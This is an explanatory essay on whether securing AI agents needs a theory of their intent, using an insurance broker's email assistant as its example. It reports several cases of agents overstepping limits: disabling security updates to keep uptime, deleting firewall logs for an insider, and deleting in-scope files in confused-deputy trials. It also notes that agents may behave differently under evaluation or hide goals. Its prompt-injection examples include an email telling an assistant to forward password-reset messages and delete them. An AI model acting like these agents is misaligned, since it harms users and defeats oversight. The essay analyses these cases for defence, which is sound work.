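# Does securing or regulating a dangerous system that can act through software require a theory of its intent?

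## The question, and three meanings of "intent"

A simple program connected to a weapon is dangerous even though the program wants nothing. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that an Atari games console in charge of nuclear launch codes would be "incredibly dangerous, despite a lack of ill intent". People who build presses, lifts and reactors manage danger without asking what the machine wants. They limit what it can reach and count how often it fails.

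AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools, have put that habit in doubt. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. They can already send messages, change databases, spend money and operate equipment. Some engineers think the old methods carry over with little change. Others think those methods rest on assumptions about what the system tends to pursue, and fail when the assumptions are wrong. They disagree about whether securing or regulating an agent requires a theory of its intent, meaning an account of its goals good enough to predict what it will do where nobody has tested it.

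A simple example shows most of the difficulties. An insurance broker installs an office assistant that can read incoming email and customer files and send email. It cannot make payments or delete anything. The worst it could do is probably send a customer's medical file to a stranger.

### How text becomes an action

The model inside the assistant only produces text, and the assistant acts through its tools. Brooker (2026), an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, stresses in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model does nothing by itself.

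A layer of ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold, connects the model to its tools. It collects the new mail, the broker's instructions and a list of available tools, and feeds them to the model as one long input. The model's output may include a line in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its fields, such as the recipient and attachment for an email. The scaffold picks out that line and passes it to the mail server, which sends the message. The scaffold then adds the server's reply to the model's input as text, and the cycle repeats. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes this arrangement and adds that some agents can control a keyboard and mouse, which in principle lets them take any action a remote worker can.

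An interface is any channel through which a system's output has an effect outside it, such as a command line, a payment form or, here, the mail tool. People can also be interfaces. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a system confined to a sealed test computer can still affect the world through its operators. If the broker signs whatever letter the assistant drafts, removing the mail tool changes little. Designers also tend to open more channels than the job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions.

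### Accidents and attacks

Safety and security professionals would both take an interest in the lost medical file, but they would start from different premises. Safety professionals try to prevent accidents, while those in security try to prevent harm that someone or something seeks to cause.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a bad line. Noise may garble the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. If the contents change by accident, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. But a person who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum, so to protect against tampering the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

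The risk of an attack is also estimated differently from the risk of an accident. Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so past data gives usable estimates, though rare surprises remain. But an attacker who controls a failure route can exploit it every time, even if accident would trigger it once in a million runs, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Security engineers therefore prefer to reason from the worst case. Assessors following NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a manual from the US standards institute for federal information systems, estimate the likelihood of an accident from historical and empirical data, but judge the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. According to the manual, adversaries also change their methods to get round the safeguards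 they meet. A threat model, which is a statement of who or what may cause harm and with what abilities, therefore often already contains a small theory of people's intent.

An agent's own misbehaviour is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues file misaligned objectives under safety because nobody intends the harm. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open how to defend against such an agent. Defending against attackers requires worst-case reasoning because they search for weak points, and an agent can do that without malice. If it tries one route after another until its task succeeds, it may also find the one-in-a-million gap. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example that involves neither an attacker nor bad luck, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

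### One misdirected mail

"Intent" can mean three things in this dispute, and the broker's lost file raises a different question under each.

A *machine goal* is what a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, with no claim about consciousness. Here the broker's engineer wants to know whether the assistant would send the file again if the details changed. Perhaps the model confused two customers with nearly identical addresses, and correcting the address book would fix the problem. Or perhaps training rewarded the assistant for closing enquiries quickly, which it can do by handing over whatever a correspondent asks for. If so, a ban on attaching medical files may only lead it to paste the same details into the body of the email. The engineer cannot distinguish these explanations from one misdirected email, but might be able to by running repeated trials under changed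 conditions.

This thin sense of "goal" owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he proposed treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour, and held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs. People do this without thinking when they predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it "knows" it would lose a rook. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply much the same test to AI, counting a system as having certain goals if attributing them helps to predict its behavioural tendencies. The test is easy to pass; Dennett applied the strategy even to a thermostat. An engineer will care whether attributing goals to the assistant helps predict anything about it that they could not predict from its design documents.

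The *authorised purpose* is what the user or owner of an agent has asked for and permits. The broker asked for replies to customers about their own policies, so emailing a stranger falls outside that purpose, whatever the cause. The broker's instructions establish this, with little need to examine the model's inner workings. However, software usually allows more than its owner has authorised, and the mail tool accepts any address. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider with no authority over IT asks a patch-installing agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

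*Legal intent* is the state of mind that a law requires before someone can be held liable. For example, the broker may have meant to disclose the file, known that it would go astray, or merely been careless. Some legal rules require purpose, others only carelessness, and a few require neither. Such questions normally concern people and companies. It is doubtful that an agent could have the required state of mind, and the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that AI programs lack it when they argue for judging the programs by objective standards of conduct.

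The three answers can differ. Suppose a stranger hides a sentence in an enquiry and the assistant follows it as an instruction. Researchers have staged this attack, known as prompt injection, in many experiments. The resulting mail breaches the authorised purpose, and any guilty mind is the stranger's, but the machine goal may be only to follow instructions wherever they appear. Now suppose the broker orders the assistant to leak a file out of spite. The assistant does what its user asked, and the legal intent is clear. In a third case, training overvalues quick replies, which produces a harmful machine goal although nobody has a guilty mind.

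### Three positions

**Limits are enough.** Brooker wants a "strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent". This is access control, meaning rules on which actions the agent may take on which resources. In the cloud version, network controls force all traffic between the agent and the outside world through a single gateway, which checks each tool call against the rules. Brooker's example is a customer-service agent that may refund no more than the purchase price, once per order. The firm can then work out the most that refunds could cost without worrying about the latest prompt injection.

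The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let A be the set of all action sequences that the rules permit, and L(a) the loss from a sequence a. If the controls hold, then for any agent whatever

loss ≤ the maximum of L(a) over all a in A.

The right-hand side does not include the agent's goals. Training and prompts, including hostile ones, can change which permitted sequence occurs, but they cannot enlarge A. For the refund agent, the maximum is the total price of the orders it can access. For the office assistant, a rule that a customer's file may go only to the address recorded in that file would have stopped the medical record from reaching the stranger, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

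Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* reaches a similar view from established security practice, which has long applied least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task needs) to both people and software. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* objects that people worried about AI risk assume agents will receive more and more power, and then argue about how to align them. Scientific American's older *Don't Fear the Terminator* argued that AI has no drive to dominate because it never went through natural selection. The case for limits is stronger without that premise, since the inequality covers even an agent with the worst goals imaginable, provided the controls hold.

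The bound can hold and still be a poor guarantee because it permits too much. A useful assistant has to write freely to customers, and the gateway will be unable to distinguish some seriously damaging emails from ordinary ones. Brooker also notes that the tools themselves must not have unexpected side effects that an agent could trigger.

**Goals matter.** Opponents can accept the inequality and still ask how anyone knows that A is complete, or that the controls will hold against this particular system. Bengio and colleagues argue at length that agents could do harm by pursuing their goals, even without malice. Sometimes the designers state a goal badly, and pursuing it literally does damage. Sometimes they state it well, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour throughout training and testing, so the difference shows only after deployment.

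That last case is the troublesome one for anyone who relies on measurement, because the system passes every test. The broker's assistant might handle ten thousand trial enquiries without a fault simply because, in the trials, closing an enquiry quickly never conflicted with protecting a customer. Ten thousand more trials of the same kind would add very little information. The problem is worse if a system can tell a test from real use, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that agents based on language models may behave differently during evaluations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with goals of its own, but too weak to act on them openly, would have reason to hide them. On this view, relying on a failure rate or a list of permissions means assuming something about what the system pursues, and nobody can check that assumption without a theory of intent.

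The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Bengio and colleagues list restricting an AI's range of actions among the ways to reduce risk, and Brooker calls alignment important but insufficient for safety. They disagree about whether to rely mainly on restriction or alignment when the possible loss is large.

**Measured propensities are enough.** A propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way under stated conditions, and it can be measured without explaining why the system behaves that way. An engineer who holds this view would want to know how often the assistant sends files to unverified addresses, for which kinds of enquiry and under what pressure, and would leave the explanation to others.

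Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have given the idea a formal shape. With an ability, more is generally better. With a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much cause failures: an incautious assistant mails files to anybody, and an overcautious one asks the broker to confirm every greeting. So they give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the tendency, and model the probability of success as

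P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the system's own position on the scale, σ is the S-shaped logistic function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A here is only a scaling factor that brings the peak to 1. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system fails by chasing the $500 and a timid one by taking the $10. The researchers then choose the θ that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. They report that values estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further traits.

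Those first experiments used multiple-choice questions about matters such as risk and a preference for red over blue, which are quite different from a case like a medical file sent to the wrong inbox. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers about described situations carry over to an agent with tools, since its inputs and possible actions are so different. Their objection counts against questionnaires but doesn't rule out measuring the agent itself at work, which is harder and more expensive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also supports restraint about explanations. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s and finds some of the same errors of method, though it doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

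The line between a propensity and a goal is not sharp. An estimate of θ that predicts behaviour on unseen tasks already does part of what a theory of intent is meant to do, and might count as one by Dennett's test. The remaining disagreement is about how far beyond the tested conditions a prediction has to reach, and whether behaviour under test is representative of behaviour elsewhere.

### What could count as evidence

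No single kind of evidence can decide among these positions. Formal results in access-control theory concern what a set of rules guarantees for any program, which is what the inequality requires. Reliability statistics bear on how many uneventful runs it takes to support a claim about rare failures, and on whether the next run resembles the past ones. Hazard analysis starts from hazards, the system states that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, and works back to the commands that produce them. The analyst has to assume something about how the person or machine issuing those commands makes decisions. Accident reports describe actual losses, but only for systems that people have already built.

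Some experiments restrict a hijacked agent and measure the damage it can still do. Others change a system's situation one part at a time to find out why it misbehaves, and these give the most direct evidence on whether it is useful to describe machines as having goals. Statutes and official guidance are evidence about which of the three meanings of intent, if any, a court or regulator must establish before it can act.

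## What access-control theory proves without knowing a system's goals

The earlier bound on losses treated A, the set of action sequences that the rules permit, as given. Computer security has a standard method for working out what A contains, which is to trace everything a program could do, regardless of what it will probably do.

### The worst-case argument

Start with the state of the broker's records on the day the assistant begins work. Apply every permitted action and write down each state that results. Then apply every permitted action to those states, and carry on until nothing new turns up. Call the whole collection R, and let B be the states the broker could not tolerate, such as one in which a stranger holds a medical file. The design is safe if R and B have no member in common:

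R ∩ B = ∅.

As with A, the agent's goals can only affect which path it takes through R. If every state in R is tolerable, the engineer doesn't need to know which path the agent prefers.

Real systems have too many states to list, so engineers use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted action keeps true. In Brooker's refund example, the invariant could be that no order has been refunded more than its purchase price. This is true at the start because the firm has refunded nothing. The rules allow only one refund per order, up to the purchase price, so each refund keeps the invariant true. By induction, it holds after any number of refunds.

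That proof needs both rules. The sample policy that Brooker prints checks only that each refund is below 500, so an agent could pay out 499 a thousand times unless the refund tool itself limited the total. He concedes that most current authorisation systems cannot express some of the constraints he would like, and that their rules tend not to combine across tools. Worst-case analysis is good at finding gaps like this because the analyst has to consider repeated refunds as well as single ones.

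### A checkpoint that no program can avoid

The argument also depends on something to enforce the rules. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the classic design for this enforcement for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed that the enemy already had an account and could write and run programs on the machine.

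The panel built its plan on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. An access matrix shows this list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The panel required that no program be able to tamper with the monitor, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

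A Honeywell computer of the time failed all of them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction turned off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to check completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

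Controls on AI agents can fail in the same ways. An agent that can edit the gateway's settings can tamper with its monitor, and one with a command line and a stored password may reach the mail server without going through the gateway. The size requirement also seems to rule out using a second language model as the monitor if a proof is needed, since nobody can yet analyse such a model completely.

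Anderson's panel had limited faith in testing a system by hiring people to attack it. If the attackers failed, the panel argued, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure. But a security proof based on the reference monitor holds only if the system identifies its users correctly, the hardware works and the building is secure. The panel also worried that the people who built or maintained the software might leave a hidden way in.

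It described the user whom the monitor must control as "presumed malicious", which is the most pessimistic assumption about intent. A designer who has planned for the worst intent has also covered milder ones, so they don't need a theory of which intent the user has.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offers eight design principles drawn from experience, several of which bear on agents. The best known, least privilege, is meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Under another, fail-safe defaults, the designer lists what is allowed and the system refuses everything else. A designer who forgets to permit something legitimate soon hears complaints, but if the designer lists forbidden actions instead and leaves one out, normal use may never reveal the gap. The paper also calls for simple protection mechanisms, because ordinary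 work does not exercise improper access routes and only close inspection will find them. A thousand ordinary enquiries that went well therefore give the broker little evidence that the protections have no gaps.

Another principle, complete mediation, requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer, which may be out of date. A further principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. For example, the broker's office could require both the assistant and a member of staff to release a medical file. Deceiving the assistant would then not be enough to get the file out, provided the member of staff reads what they are releasing.

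### Brooker's box

Brooker argues for applying this tradition to agents because it preserves the flexibility that makes them useful. An ordinary program gets stuck when a data format changes or an unexpected case comes up, whereas an agent can often find another way. Developers who try to make an agent safe from the inside, through prompts or training, have to restrict that flexibility. Brooker would instead leave the agent's reasoning fairly free and restrict its side effects, such as changed files, payments and calls to other services. He still values careful prompting because it raises the success rate and lowers costs.

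He also believes that others have already done much of the work, because cloud services are generally built to limit their clients as if they were badly intentioned. Many engineers agree with the general approach. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the agent's model the dominant defence. Its own policy also rejects values that do not fit a calibrated model of the machine's physics.

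The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* makes the case with the example of a bank teller who follows every procedure and still helps a fraudster. The bank relies on transaction limits and audit flags to catch what the teller cannot see. The comparison is fair for large or unusual transactions but weaker for the broker, because a letter with the wrong enclosure looks much like any other letter.

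An access-control policy does depend on the intent of the owner who writes it. The Amazon product that Brooker describes can translate a plain-language description into formal rules, but if the description leaves out something the owner meant, the gateway will enforce the wrong rule. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorisation language whose core has proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its monitor blocks a call that breaks the policy even when the agent proposes the call deliberately, but it cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. The designer therefore has to know the authorised purpose in some detail, but does not need to know the machine's goal.

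### Eight versions of the office assistant

Suppose the broker can switch three permissions on or off separately: reading customer files, reading incoming mail and sending messages. This gives eight possible designs. The last two columns show whether a customer's file can reach a stranger, under two assumptions about the source of the threat.

| Customer files | Incoming mail | Sending | Leak possible if only incoming mail can cause it | Leak possible if the assistant itself can cause it |
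|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| yes | yes | yes | **yes** | **yes** |

If the only danger is that a stranger's email hijacks the assistant, the assistant can leak private data only if it reads text from strangers, has access to that data and can send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He explains that language models follow instructions in whatever text they read, and cannot reliably tell their operator's instructions from anyone else's because all the text reaches them as one sequence. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination, and distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a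 failing grade in web security.

Now suppose the assistant itself may cause the leak. It might confuse two customers, or training might have rewarded it for sending correspondents whatever closes an enquiry. A leak no longer requires a hostile email, so any design that can both read the customer files and send messages is unsafe. The row that changes is the design that can do both but can't open the inbox. Somebody might well want such an assistant, for example to write renewal notices from the customer files.

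The permissions in that row are the same under both assumptions. An engineer who adopts the stricter assumption needs no theory of intent, but has to give up the renewal notices or find further rules to make them safe. The more lenient assumption is that the model will not leak files unless somebody tells it to. This may well be true of a particular model, but access-control theory cannot show it.

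Even the lenient column depends on describing the permissions correctly. Customer files can include text that outsiders wrote, such as a claim form, and *Agenra* notes that a trusted retrieval tool can return an attacker's words. Access to files plus the power to send may then amount to the full trifecta. Removing the mail tool may not remove the power to send, because, as Willison points out, an agent can leak stolen data in the web address of an image it loads. The table counts only customer files as secrets, but an inbox holds secrets too. In one of Willison's examples, an email asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

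### Permissions that expire

The broker could also let permissions change during a task. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives an example that suits the stricter assumption. A monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. In the second state, the monitor stops the program if the program tries to send anything. The rule works whatever the program is trying to do, as long as the designer has found every way to read a file and every way to send.

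Under the more lenient assumption, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a similar result, with the help of a proof checker, for agents that settle on a plan of tool calls before they read any untrusted text. The paper compares each agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if a prompt injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the hypothetical version. Sharing its owner's free times therefore doesn't make an assistant insecure if it is supposed to share them with anyone who asks.

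In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web page whose address includes that number. If the agent can still fetch pages, the attacker receives the number. The theorem shows that the agent is secure if the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Withdrawing the tools just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because its memory may already hold private data from an earlier session.

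The proof covers every way the model might mistake text for instructions, provided that each injected instruction triggers at most one call and the moments at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Dongol leaves for future work the case where the secret or the monitor's refusals affect when the model obeys. The proof also doesn't cover agents that let the model pick each step as it goes, because the twin would then have no fixed plan to follow. The theorem therefore protects against a model that mistakes text for instructions, but not against an agent that finds another route after a refusal or leaks a file without being instructed to.

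### Whether a permission can leak

So far, only the monitor has changed permissions. In larger systems, programs can pass permissions to one another. For example, a manager might share a folder with an assistant, which then creates a helper and gives it some of the assistant's access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can tell in advance where a permission might end up.

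The model consists of an access matrix and a finite set of commands. A command first checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying users, programs and files. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

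Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They showed that changes to an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject with its own row in the matrix, and the symbol in that cell by a right the subject holds over itself. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order, and a further right marks the machine's position and current state. Every step of the machine becomes a command that deletes a few rights and adds others. The right that represents the machine's final state therefore appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for all Turing machines, so none can predict all leaks. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can correctly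 determine which starting matrices allow a leak.

This result does not rule out verification, because a designer needs to check only one system and can choose one that is easy to check. Harrison and colleagues did not want it to discourage people who verify operating systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command does only one thing, though they considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create new users or files, but answering it may take impractically long. A textbook chapter, *Foundational Results*, recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year that can be checked in time proportional to its size. The broker can make the check even easier by giving the assistant no command that grants rights or creates accounts. The assistant then cannot change the matrix, so the broker only has to read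 it.

The definition of safety is useful only with some human judgement. The owner of a file can usually give others access to it, so on a literal reading almost every interesting system leaks. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" subjects, those the owner trusts not to pass the right on, before running the test. Deciding whether an AI agent is reliable in this sense requires predicting its behaviour. A cautious analyst can avoid that prediction by leaving the agent in the test, but will then reject more designs.

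### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm without gaining any new permission. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators allowed it to write to files there. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

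Every access in the story passed its check. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the customer's. It was meant to use its own for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents". Adding more rules did not help much, because each extra permission opened holes in programs that had been secure and each extra restriction broke legitimate ones. Eventually, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

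Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer with no token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. The operating system would not need to guess what the compiler meant, because the compiler would specify which permission it was using by choosing a token.

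An office assistant that obeys a stranger's email is a deputy of the same kind, since it uses the broker's authority to carry out the stranger's instructions. But a language model receives all its text as one sequence and cannot be relied on to keep two sources of authority apart, so the surrounding software must separate them. The software could start a new session for each incoming email and give it a token that opens only the sender's own file. A session started by a stranger's email could then open no files, assuming the software can verify who sent it.

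Tokens limit where an agent can do damage, but the agent can still misuse what it can reach within that limit. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests of an external monitor for an agent that manages files. In 1,350 trials in a sealed test environment, the agent removed no files outside its token's scope. But it deleted files inside that scope in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials.

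### Rules about purpose

Schneider's main result describes which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run. Whether a run breaks the rule must therefore depend on that run alone, and any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. The violation must also be permanent, since the monitor cannot allow it on the chance that later steps will correct it.

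Many useful rules, including ordinary access control, meet these conditions, but others do not. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver. It also cannot exactly enforce a rule that no information flows from a secret to a message, because whether information flowed depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Schneider's partial remedy is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the designer wants. For example, forbidding all messages after a file has been read stops its contents from leaking, but also blocks many harmless messages. Monitors that can insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some additional rules.

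A rule such as "send medical files only to handle claims" restricts the purpose of an action. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) studied similar rules in health-privacy law in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. They argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. In their example, a doctor forwards a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor owns, and the reason may be diagnosis or profit. Because a doctor can do exactly the same things for either reason, an auditor who sees only the actions can never be certain which it was.

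Together, the two results suggest that a monitor of tool calls cannot enforce a purpose rule exactly, though neither paper draws this inference for AI agents. Two assistants might each open a customer's file and send it to the same specialist, one because the claim needs a medical opinion, the other because it learned in training that sending files to anyone with a medical title closes enquiries. The purpose rule allows only the first. But the steps are identical, so the monitor has to treat both assistants alike and cannot detect the violation, however long it watches. The inference would fail if the monitor could also read the model's plans reliably, but whoever built that monitor would already have something close to a theory of intent.

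The two mailings are equally harmless to the customer, but the difference between them matters because the assistants will behave differently when someone with a false medical title writes in. A broker who wants only to prevent bad mailings can therefore use a substitute rule about visible steps, such as letting the assistant send a file to a specialist only after a claims handler has opened a claim and named that specialist. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) develops this idea by treating a purpose as a plan. Its framework checks whether a user may take an action for a stated purpose and whether that purpose can still be achieved.

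Auditors can also rule out purposes after the fact. Tschantz and colleagues model the doctor's situation, score how well each action serves treatment, and calculate the best plans. If none of those plans includes forwarding the X-ray, for example because it already made the diagnosis plain, then the doctor did not forward it for treatment. This method catches some violations but misses any where the action also fits a legitimate plan.

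### Useful permissions are dangerous ones

Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by his definition. Somebody therefore has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. The broker's assistant mostly answers mail, which it cannot do if the monitor withdraws its permission to send as soon as it opens a message. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another monitor for agents, argues that whether an action is authorised often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse must either block legitimate work or let some attacks through.

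One way engineers can ease this problem is to grant only permissions whose misuse they can undo. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that manages a fleet of electric vehicles and may reduce a vehicle's power within set limits, a step that an operator can reverse. *Kairos* holds back an agent's actions and checks them before they take effect. This suits database changes, which the system can prepare and then discard. It helps less with messages to outsiders, which nobody can recall once sent, so the monitor must judge those correctly beforehand.

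Human approval is another option, but how well it protects depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and her approval allows the agent to send one message of any content. An injected instruction can use up that approval to send her private data, and her real reply then never goes out. If she instead approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text. The broker could adopt this stricter version, but would then have to read every letter before it went out, and probably bought the assistant to save that time.

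Suppose the broker settles for the rule that a customer's file may go only to the address recorded in it. The rule is easy to enforce, but if someone has tampered with the recorded address, the monitor will follow the rule and still send the file to the wrong person. *Agenra* acknowledges the same problem with compromised directories. Even with correct addresses, the assistant can tell a customer that a lapsed policy is still in force, or quote a price the insurer will not honour. These messages use the same tool and address as good ones, and the monitor may not have access to the facts that make them harmful. The broker cannot remove them from A without also removing the useful replies. The maximum loss may then be more than the business can bear, and the broker will want to know how often the assistant is likely to make such mistakes.

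## What reliability testing can and cannot show

The simplest way to estimate how often the assistant fails is to give it trial enquiries and count the failures. Suppose it handles 10,000 enquiries without sending a customer's details to the wrong person. That is encouraging, but an assistant that fails once in 20,000 enquiries would pass the same test about 60% of the time.

### The rule of three

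Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to interpret a clean record. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. Assume that p never changes and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

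(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of completing n tests without a failure, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember this bound when they read of a complication rate of zero. A hundred operations without a particular complication show only that its risk is probably below 3%.

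The broker's 10,000 clean trials put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If the office answers 50,000 enquiries a year, that allows up to 15 misdirected files annually. To lower the bound to one in a million, the broker would need three million clean trials, equal to 60 years of the office's enquiries. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the broker would then need 4.7 million trials.

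The bound depends on assumptions as well as on the number of trials. If the tester wrote 50 enquiries and produced the other 9,950 by changing names and dates, the trials are far from independent. In the worst case they count as only 50, which raises the bound to about 6%. The results also apply only to the version of the assistant that was tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change of prompt, model or tool calls for retesting whatever it affects. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the broker may have to restart the count each time.

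The calculation does not involve the assistant's goals. If the broker can accept a few errors in every 10,000 letters, and the trials resemble the office's work, counting errors is enough.

### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems have to be much more reliable. For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give t ≈ 3/λ. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

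The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also contains many critical systems, each of which could fail.

Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. They also asked whether programmers could show that level of reliability sooner by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental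 program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long run without failures to rule that out.

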